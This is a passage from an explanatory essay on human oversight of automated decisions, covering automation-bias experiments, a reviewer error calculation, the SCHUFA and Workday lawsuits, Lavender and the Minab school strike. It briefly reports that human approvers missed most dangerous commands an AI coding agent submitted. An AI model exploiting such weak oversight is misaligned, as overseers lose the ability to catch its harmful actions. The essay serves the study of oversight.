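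Limits that do not depend on software are easier to verify. A drone with one warhead can attack only once, and a drone whose battery lasts twenty minutes cannot search for an hour. Inspectors could check both limits without seeing any code, using a drone that a government showed them or an enemy had captured. A treaty that outsiders could verify might therefore begin with rules about batteries, fuel and warheads. These rules would work better for small drones than for large aircraft, which need long range just to reach the battlefield.

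The limits on a drone's target types and search area usually exist only in software. Governments could let outside observers watch tests in which a drone meets civilian lorries or reaches the edge of its permitted area. A successful test would show that the drone can obey its limits, but an officer could load different ones the next day. Investigators would need a record of the drone's target profile, area and launch time that the army could not alter afterwards to find out what limits it had in a real attack. A treaty could require every autonomous weapon to keep such a record, but investigators would still depend on the army to hand it over.

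## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Investigators could learn from a record of a drone's settings which targets an army had allowed it to attack, but not whether an officer checking the drone's choices would have noticed a wrong one. Many rules on automated decisions depend on somebody noticing such mistakes. Canada's directive, California's law on dismissals and the Platform Work Directive all require a person to be involved before the software's most harmful decisions take effect. These rules have other purposes, such as giving a worker someone to argue with, but they are also based on the assumption that the person improves the decision.

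Psychologists have tested for decades whether human reviewers catch software's mistakes, and their results give reason to doubt that adding a reviewer is enough. Reviewers catch some mistakes, miss others, and add new ones by overruling the software when it is right.

### Soldiers, officials and recruiters

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at its wings and tail. After answering, they received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

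People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after receiving its advice. The figure was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But a person who changes an answer may be correcting their own mistake, so these figures measure how often the advice swayed people, not how many of the AI's errors they caught. Many participants could also hardly do the task. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice images right, compared with the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

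Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI gave wrong advice about one of the easier images, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of practice images right against the public's 52%, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this and for knowledge of AI. The researchers think military training may explain the gap, though they cannot prove it. The two groups also took the survey at different times. The public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025.

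Less reassuringly, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained. That adviser was as likely to be wrong as the untested one, so the extra trust was misplaced. It would have been sensible if the description had reflected a real difference in accuracy. A manufacturer's claims about testing could mislead a real officer in the same way.

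In three Dutch experiments on public service decisions, published in 2023, the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, though, they more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

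Reviewers who agree selectively like this can make decisions discriminatory even when the software is unbiased. The third experiment, with civil servants, did not show the pattern. It took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm that the Dutch authorities had used to look for childcare benefit fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect the scandal had made officials more careful.

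Hiring software may be biased. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose three of five candidates to interview for jobs such as housekeeper and nurse practitioner, with four minutes for each shortlist. People chose white and non-white candidates equally often without AI or with neutral recommendations. When a simulated AI favoured one group, people favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. The recommendations influenced even some people who thought poorly of them.

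These participants' choices were understandable, because four of the five candidates had equal credentials, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Someone who accepted the AI's choice was often just breaking a tie. The discrimination appears only when somebody counts the choices across hundreds of shortlists, so even a careful reviewer has little chance of noticing it when she sees one shortlist at a time.

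Professional experience does not seem to solve the problem. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), published for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment in which 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a biased one. They followed the biased AI as readily as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination, according to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness.

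### When people and software do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. In most cases, then, the experimenters would have got better results by using only the stronger of the two.

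The average covers two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's own.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe one team that used the same design and equally accurate software for different tasks:

| Task | Software alone | People alone | People with software |
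|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% right | 55% right | 69% right |
| Identifying birds | 73% right | 81% right | 90% right |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. If they are right, competence matters more for catching errors than any other condition of meaningful control. It is also the hardest condition to maintain, because more tasks will come to resemble the hotel reviews as software improves, and a reviewer who improved results in 2023 may be making them worse now.

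Few experiments have tested reviewers with the language models of 2026. The West Point and hiring experiments used simulated advice. In Anthropic's test this year, paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands that Claude Code submitted for their approval. This test is closer to current practice but covers only one kind of work.

### Why reviewers go wrong

Rare mistakes are hard to spot. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for particular objects, and the searchers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers of good software are in the second situation, because it rarely makes mistakes. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving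 the software can therefore make its reviewer worse at catching the mistakes that remain. Kahn and colleagues add that AI errors now tend to look plausible, which makes them harder to notice.

What the reviewer sees first also matters. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms together with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists could see the mammogram the whole time. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from about 80% to 20%.

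Reviewers are more likely to miss a machine's mistakes when they have other work to do. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people in a flight simulator became poor at noticing an automated system's failures if the system had been consistently reliable and they had other tasks. They noticed failures well when watching the system was their only task. A personnel officer who checks software between meetings is more like the people who had other tasks.

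Reviewers can also trust software too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake often abandon it, even after watching it outperform a human. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the Vincennes had correctly identified the Iranian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification. In 2003, Patriot missile crews trusted their system too much. Their batteries mistook friendly aircraft for threats in two accidents that killed three people, which Horowitz and Kahn attribute partly to the automated identification and partly to a practice of defaulting to the automated settings. An order to trust machines less might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would not have helped the crew of the Vincennes.

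It is hard to say how common such distrust is. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Since the advice was correct in only about half the trials, people would have had to reject correct advice nine times in ten. The researchers seem to have counted everyone who kept their first answer, including those who already agreed with the AI.

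### A thousand decisions

A reviewer who seems competent can increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose a ride-hailing company's software recommends closing 1,000 accounts for fraud, and 50 of the drivers are honest. A reviewer corrects 40% of these mistakes, so 20 honest drivers keep their accounts and 30 lose them. She also overturns 3% of the 950 correct recommendations, which lets an average of 28.5 fraudsters stay. The company then makes an average of 58.5 wrong decisions, compared with 50 without her.

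Her 3% looks tiny beside her 40%, but it applies to 19 times as many cases. Let *e* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions that she overturns. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*), or equivalently *c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*.

Here the right-hand side is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, but she is only about 13 times as likely.

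| Arrangement | Mistakes corrected | Right decisions overturned | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| The original reviewer | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| She corrects 60% of mistakes | 30 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| She overturns only 1% of right decisions | 20 | 9.5 | 39.5 |
| Two reviewers must agree to overturn | 8 | 0.9 | 42.9 |
| She checks only the 200 most doubtful cases | 16 | 4.8 | 38.8 |

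If she became 50% better at finding mistakes, the benefit would barely cover her wages. Making her slower to overrule the software helps much more. The fifth arrangement, which assumes that the two reviewers judge independently, reduces the total but saves only eight honest drivers. The last arrangement assumes that the 200 doubtful cases contain 40 of the 50 mistakes. It helps even if she gets no better, though she probably would, because she would have five times as long for each case.

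Whether review reduces mistakes depends as much on the software's error rate as on the reviewer's. If the software had made 100 mistakes, the original reviewer would have reduced the total to 87, but if it had made only 10, she would have raised the total to about 36. With her error rates, review reduces the total only when the software is wrong more than about 7% of the time.

The calculation so far treats all mistakes as equally bad, which hardly anyone believes. The reviewer saves 20 honest drivers but lets off about 28 fraudsters. That trade is worthwhile if wrongly penalizing an honest driver is more than 1.4 times as bad as letting off a fraudster. Most people would probably set the ratio higher, unless the fraudster is a danger to passengers.

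Military strikes are a clearer case. An officer who vetoes 28 lawful attacks to prevent 20 on civilians has made more mistakes than the software, and an experiment that scored only accuracy would rank her below it, but few people outside the army would want her removed. A reviewer who can only stop harm, not order it, may be worth having at error rates that would be unacceptable for approving holiday requests.

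### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, an American researcher on governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules that require human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies. He argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the official who checks each result.

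Suppose a benefits office buys software that wrongly accuses many claimants of fraud. If a rule requires human oversight, the office can answer critics by saying that a caseworker approves every accusation, when it would otherwise have to defend the software's accuracy. Critics may accept that answer even though nobody has counted how many false accusations the caseworker stops. Green calls this "a false sense of security". Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, which comments on the hiring experiment, also finds that rules calling for a human in the loop fall short.

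Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then examine the justification and approve or reject it.

The second half of his argument is hard to answer. Knowing that the company in the example has a reviewer doesn't tell anyone whether it makes 39 mistakes or 58. An army that says a human is always in the loop reveals no more about how many mistakes it makes than the benefits office does.

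Human reviewers sometimes catch the machine's mistakes. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused software to show wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even when overriding them needed a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had their own evidence, because they had heard the calls and could look up the families' records.

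Proof beforehand also has limits. Updates change the software, and a reviewer who was alert in a two-week trial may be bored after a year. An agency would have to repeat the test, which a small one may not be able to afford. Green's argument is also little help with systems already in use. If the ride-hailing company dismissed its reviewer, 20 more honest drivers would lose their accounts. It would make more sense to keep the reviewer, require the company to measure what she achieves, and forbid it from using her as an excuse for bad software.

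### What helps reviewers

Some designs do make review better, though usually at a cost.

The obvious remedy for the radiologists' problem is to ask people to judge before they see the software's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this on 199 people doing a nutrition task. They also tested making people wait for the AI's answer and making them ask for it. Taken together, the three designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than when the advice and an explanation appeared immediately, but people liked the most effective designs least.

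Judging first may also make people stubborn. In a 2022 experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. If judging first led the invented reviewer to correct 60% of the machine's mistakes but wrongly overrule 5% of its correct decisions, the company would end up with 67.5 mistakes. The aircraft experiments don't show what difference judging first makes, because every participant did it.

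Airport software inserts pictures of guns and knives into the X-rays of real bags, so that screeners regularly have something to find. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets later, when they were rare. A company could likewise add old cases it knows were wrongful closures to a reviewer's queue. This would also measure how often she catches mistakes. If she caught 20 of 50 planted mistakes, her true rate would probably be between about 26% and 54%. The company should also plant clear cases of fraud, or she will learn to overrule everything.

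The evidence for giving reviewers fewer cases is mostly indirect, such as the flight simulator experiment. Still, a reviewer with fewer cases would have time to phone somebody, and the easy cases are the ones to drop. The Berlin research institute HIIG calls human judgement indispensable in lending when a case is ambiguous. Vaccaro and colleagues also favour giving software only the parts of a task at which it is clearly better. But only three of the experiments they collected divided the work in advance, and the average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to rule out no gain.

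Explanations are a popular remedy, but the evidence for them is weaker. Across the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected, adding an explanation or a confidence level to the AI's answer made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the best designs make people check the answer independently, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding.

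Preparing reviewers can help a little. Cordula Kupfer and colleagues found in 2023 that people choosing job applicants checked more thoroughly after hearing that the system made errors. Reminding them that they were responsible for the decision had no such effect, which is a problem for laws that rely on responsibility to keep people careful. In the University of Washington's hiring experiment, taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes, a modest gain compared with how much the AI had influenced their choices.

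The most promising change may be to give reviewers evidence that the software lacks, as the hotline staff had. In most of the experiments, the reviewer looked at the same picture or CV that the machine had processed, and had to judge it more accurately than the machine did. A reviewer who phones the courier and hears about the injured cyclist can see that the software was wrong without being better at analysing the same data. Uber's reviewers in Kraków never spoke to the drivers, so their conditions were close to those in the experiments.

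### From the laboratory to real decisions

The aircraft task leaves out much of what affects decisions in combat. An officer may have drone footage, colleagues and a lawyer to consult, and can sometimes wait. She may also be exhausted, and her commander may want targets. Her mistakes can kill people, whereas a cadet's mistake about a drawing of a wing could not. The cadets' only reward was a bonus worth 0.1% of their course points.

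The AI's error rate was also unrealistic. It was wrong in about half the trials, and no army would knowingly field a system that bad. People miss more mistakes when mistakes are rare, so a real officer might follow wrong advice more often than the cadets' 8.3%. But she would also have better information than the cadets had, which would tend to lower that rate, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

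The hiring experiments are closer to the real task, since recruiters read CVs quickly with a recommendation beside them. But participants never had to work with the people they chose. A manager who will work with the new hire has a reason to choose carefully, but also more opportunity to act on a prejudice. In Hoffman's study of job tests, managers who overrode the score hired people who left sooner, which suggests that real stakes do not guarantee good corrections. Aylin Caliskan, the University of Washington study's senior author, told HCAMag that it is "almost impossible" to get access to real hiring data.

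A field trial of modest size could settle much of this. Suppose a delivery company lets its software recommend closing accounts but closes none until a reviewer has decided. When the reviewer agrees with the software, the review changes nothing, so the company only has to investigate the cases in which the reviewer overruled it. Investigators would call the courier, the restaurant and anyone else who knew what had happened. If more than half of the overrulings were right, review reduced the number of mistakes.

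The reviewer in the invented example would overrule about 48 of every 1,000 decisions and be right in 20 of them, or 41%. About 250 overrulings, from roughly 5,000 decisions, would usually be enough to distinguish 41% from 50%. The investigators should also receive some cases in which the reviewer and the software agreed, without being told which cases those are. This would keep them impartial and show how many mistakes both had missed.

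To compare designs, the company could randomly assign cases to reviewers who see the software's answer before judging, reviewers who see it only after judging, and reviewers who speak to the courier. Few companies will volunteer, because the results could help couriers sue them. Regulators could make such a trial part of the evaluation that the Platform Work Directive already requires every two years.

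An army could use a training range to test whether crews catch a targeting system's mistakes. Crews would review the system's recommended targets for whole shifts, with decoys and actors on the ground, and perhaps one recommendation in a hundred would be wrong. Officers could also test whether a crew that had studied the area beforehand caught more of the errors. The exercise would not reproduce the fear of being killed, so a crew would probably do worse in battle than on the range.

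## Whether control must cover recommendations

When a crew approves every target on a list after a glance, the list in practice determines what they attack, even though the crew still counts as making the decision because no weapon fires until they agree. Similarly, a bank clerk may refuse everyone whose credit score is too low, and a recruiter may never open the applications at the bottom of a ranking.

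Most rules on human control apply to the final act, such as a military strike, a refusal or a dismissal. People disagree about whether the rules should also apply to decision-support systems, which rank, score or recommend while a person formally decides. Canada's directive covers software that only supports an official's decision. The weapons talks leave such software out, and until 2023 it was unclear how far European data protection law applied to it.

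### The credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether someone will repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in general terms, but said the weight of each factor was a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. When the data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, she took it to court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

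Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions. Nobody doubted that SCHUFA's computers produced the score without human help, but Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that it was unclear whether a score SCHUFA sends to a bank is a "decision".

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it grants, refuses or ends a contract. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases", a phrase quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. They also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap. The lender could say that an employee had decided, SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

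According to Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the ruling places the duties of Article 22 on the scoring agency as well as the lender. It does not ban credit scores. An agency can still rely on one of the article's exceptions, and the CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law authorises this kind of scoring, as Michalsons notes.

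### Rankings of applicants and fraud scores on drivers

Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* recommends the judgment to lawyers in every field, because automated decisions are now common in employment and local government too. On the CJEU's reasoning, the same ranking of job applicants could be advice about those whose CVs the manager read and compared, but an automated decision about the hundreds whose CVs the manager never opened.

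It is less clear who would owe those applicants an explanation. SCHUFA decides for itself how to calculate its scores, but a software supplier often processes applications on an employer's instructions, in which case the employer has the main duties. If the supplier did count as making the decision, it would struggle to qualify for an exception, because it has no contract with the applicants and they can hardly refuse consent if they want the job.

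A fraud score on a driver is harder to classify. Suppose a ride-hailing company's staff review every driver who scores above 80 and close 97 out of 100 of those accounts. This resembles the bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score, but the staff may agree with the score either because they copy it or because the trip records really do show fraud. A reviewer who phones the driver, reads the records and then closes the account has made her own decision, even if she usually reaches the same result as the software. The 97% rate is a good reason to investigate how the staff review accounts, but it isn't enough to establish whether they make their own decisions.

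If she does copy the score, the driver can use the ruling to ask for an explanation of the score as an automated decision, even though a person closed his account.

### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are hearing a similar argument about hiring software. Derek Mobley says he made more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used Workday's screening tools (HR Dive, 2026). In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. He and other applicants allege that its tools disadvantage people because of their age, race, sex or disability. Workday denies this and, like SCHUFA, says its customers decide. It said in a statement that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" (The Spokesman-Review, *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*).

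The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than others, intentionally or not. She also allowed the applicants to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

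In May 2025 Lin let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that she found Mobley had sufficiently alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". In March 2026 she confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. In June she let the California claims proceed, and lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* said she had treated Workday as potentially responsible itself for discrimination, not as a passive vendor.

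The applicants then asked to represent everyone the tools had screened, potentially millions of people. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that for most members of the group there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. According to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a machine translation of a Reuters report, Workday also says most of its customers never used the feature that compares a CV with a job posting. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the tools discriminated against anyone.

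Workday's best argument is that someone would have to examine each employer separately, because one recruiter may read only the highest-scoring applications while another ignores the scores. This is a good reason to doubt that one trial could answer the question for every applicant, but it also implies that a score could decide the outcome at some employers.

Workday makes a weaker argument when it points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applicants for most jobs get one or the other, so this shows little about the feature's effect. A better comparison would be how often similar applicants reached an interview before and after an employer switched the feature on. Testing the age claim would also require the applicants' ages, which are not in the data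 Workday handed over.

### Why advice falls outside the weapons talks

A decision-support system is not an autonomous weapon because it cannot attack without an operator's intervention. Suppose software proposes a building as a target, an officer approves it, and a missile flies to the coordinates she enters. Because the software does not fire the missile and the missile does not select its target, neither fits the experts' description of an autonomous weapon, no matter how quickly she approved the target.

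The description contains no way to measure how much thought an approval involves, though one could argue that an officer who approves without thinking has not intervened. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy does not fill the gap, since it too is about weapons. A declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 mentions decision-support systems, and dozens of governments have endorsed it, but it is not binding.

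Under the law of war, the officer must still do everything feasible to verify that the building is a military objective, whether the suggestion came from a colleague or a computer. The talks have not produced any guidance on how much checking a computer's suggestion needs.

### What officers said about Lavender

The best-known claims about such a system concern Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, after interviewing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

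According to the officers, staff manually checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was correct for 90% of them. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure the person was a man.

If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list of 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one person could review every name in about 206 hours. Both figures are only illustrations, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, the error rate depends on whom it counted as a militant, and the 20 seconds comes from one man's account of his own work.

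The army denied the central claim. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that its analysts must examine each target independently. Nobody outside the army has published records that would show who is right. The testimony of six officers with direct experience is serious evidence, but readers cannot check their accounts because the officers are unnamed.

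Even if the army were right to describe the system as a database, that would not settle whether human control must cover its recommendations. Analysts are using it as a database only if they examine the information it contains. If they approve an attack on a man because his name is in it, his entry has determined the decision.

### The Iran war and the school in Minab

The United States also used AI-supported targeting in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli forces used the Maven Smart System to help them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Palantir, an American company, makes Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven combined radar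 signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposed how to attack it.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds, citing earlier reports, that Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The forces struck a similar number of targets, but these were not necessarily the ones Claude suggested. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said people made the final decisions about what to attack and when.

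On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* counts 168 dead. President Trump blamed Iran without offering evidence, ProPublica reported. An initial American military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

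The Pentagon has apparently not released its full investigation, so most of what is known about the causes comes from officials who described it to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises their account. The school stood on land that once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed that it had a playground and that walls and separate entrances now divided it from the compound. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

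Bloomberg reported that the investigators named flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI as contributing factors. The over-reliance was a mistake about what the software would do. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Officials also blamed cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and an order for an overwhelming first assault that left less time to finish the target list. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

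None of this reporting establishes that an AI system chose the school. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had already blamed people in March. In April, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) placed the strike in a series of American attacks on the wrong people, including one on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015. The later reports are compatible with that view, because relying too heavily on software is a human error.

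Still, the staff's expectation matters to the dispute about recommendations. If they thought Maven would warn them about stale intelligence, they could have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound, and the software would have influenced the decision without recommending anything. Requiring someone to look at a recent image before approving a target might have saved the school, while a rule that applied only to weapons that attack by themselves would have made no difference to this strike.

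Existing law may already have required that. Amnesty argued that the United States failed to take all feasible precautions, and a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Members of Congress want the Pentagon to publish its findings. A House bill would require the Pentagon to submit its report to a committee within 30 days of completing it. In October, officials said the report had been all but complete for several months, but the Pentagon still called the investigation ongoing, and the 30 days would not start until the report is complete.

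### Two different tests

Under European data protection law, a court considers how much a recommendation influenced the decision, while governments in the weapons talks consider whether the machine attacked by itself. The two tests lead to opposite conclusions in some of the most important cases.

The officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each name added hardly anything to Lavender's rating, so the rating would be the decision by the CJEU's reasoning, yet he counted as a human in the loop under the weapons test. A bank clerk who clicks "refuse" whenever the score is low would also pass that test, so under it the woman in the SCHUFA case would have had no claim. The GDPR does not govern what an army does in battle, so this compares only the reasoning, not legal duties.

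One advantage of the weapons test is that an engineer can usually tell from a drone's design whether it can attack without approval, so governments can ban or limit such drones before anyone uses them. Nobody can tell from a scoring system's design how heavily people will rely on it. The test therefore suits machines that fire, but it is very poor at catching cases where a person approves a recommendation without really judging it. A list of targets can lead to as many deaths as an autonomous drone, so it is hard to defend requiring meaningful human control only for the drone.

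### The case against covering advice

Opponents of wider rules object, with good practical reason, that nearly all analysis is advice of some kind. Before a strike, staff may use software to translate an intercepted call, forecast the wind, count vehicles in a photograph and estimate the damage to nearby houses. When a recruiter searches her inbox, the software shows her some applications before others. If a person had to control each of these steps as closely as the final decision, work would be impractically slow.

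Relying heavily on advice can also be sensible. A doctor who nearly always follows blood test results still makes the decision herself. And strict duties could discourage software that protects people. NDTV reported that targeting experts hope automated checks against public maps could flag anomalies for human review. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab.

Supporters can reply that the rules could apply to advice only when software singles out a person or a target, the decision could do grave harm, and whoever decides relies heavily on the result. A wind forecast singles out nobody, so the rules would not cover it. The inbox search puts some applicants first, but the rules should not cover it if the recruiter then reads every application. The doctor knows what the blood test measures and how often it is wrong, and can order another, so she has control even when she agrees with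 the result. A map check that can only remove targets needs less control than software that adds them, as long as staff do not assume that every target it leaves in is safe to attack.

This narrower rule creates uncertainty, because the same software might be advice in one army unit and the decision in another, depending on how busy the officers are. SCHUFA's legal duties now depend partly on what lenders do with its scores. It would be fairer to put the main duty on the organisation that acts on the recommendation, because it can see and change how its own staff behave.

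### Records that would settle it

An organisation could keep a few records to find out whether its software advises or decides. The most obvious is the override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject. A rate near zero is a warning, but it may only mean that the software is good, as with the driver's fraud score. Managers should not set a target for the rate, because reviewers would reject sound recommendations to meet it.

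The time spent on each case helps to interpret the override rate. If a file takes four minutes to read and the typical reviewer closes it after 20 seconds, she is not reading it. Long times prove less, since she can leave a file open while doing something else. It is better to record what she opened, whether she contacted the person concerned, and whether she wrote down her own view before seeing the software's.

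Employers that use a cut-off score can check whether it affects who gets an interview, using records they probably already have. Suppose recruiters are supposed to consider everyone, but the software marks applicants who score 60 or more as "recommended". Applicants who score 59 and 60 should be almost equally good. If 2% of those with 59 get an interview and 45% of those with 60 do, the label determines who gets one. If the figures are 43% and 45%, the recruiters are apparently basing their choices on something else. Employers can learn little from this comparison about applicants far below the cut-off, whom any recruiter might reject.

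A company can also hide the fraud score from reviewers in some randomly chosen cases. Suppose reviewers close 95% of flagged accounts when they see the score and 70% of similar accounts when they see only the trip records. The score would have changed the result in at least 25 of every 100 cases. The company would have to mix in drivers the software had not flagged, or reviewers would know that every driver in the queue was under suspicion.

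For military targets, the records should include the date of the newest image, the sources staff opened, how long they took, and who rejected or changed a recommendation at each stage. All the stages matter because a commander may approve every name on a list after analysts have already removed half of them. An army could keep individual targets secret and still give a parliamentary committee the totals, including how many strikes it approved without a recent image.

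Organisations may prefer not to know, or not to reveal, how much their staff add to a software recommendation. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court expected the company to show that its reviewers had made a real difference. Judges and regulators could expect the same whenever a recommendation leads to serious harm. If an organisation keeps no record of what its staff added, the court or regulator could presume that the software made the decision.

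## Whether control can survive time pressure

A reviewer needs at least several minutes to open the file, phone the courier and write down her own view, while a crew defending a ship against a missile may have one minute. Many officers conclude that speed makes human approval impossible, and that an army that insists on it will lose to one that doesn't. Supporters of stricter rules answer that people should give a machine a smaller task if nobody has time to judge what it does.

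Governments do not follow either view consistently. They let machines fire at incoming missiles and disagree about drones that lose contact with their operators, but several have promised that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Time pressure cannot explain the difference, because a president may also have only minutes to decide on a nuclear strike.

### How long a crew has

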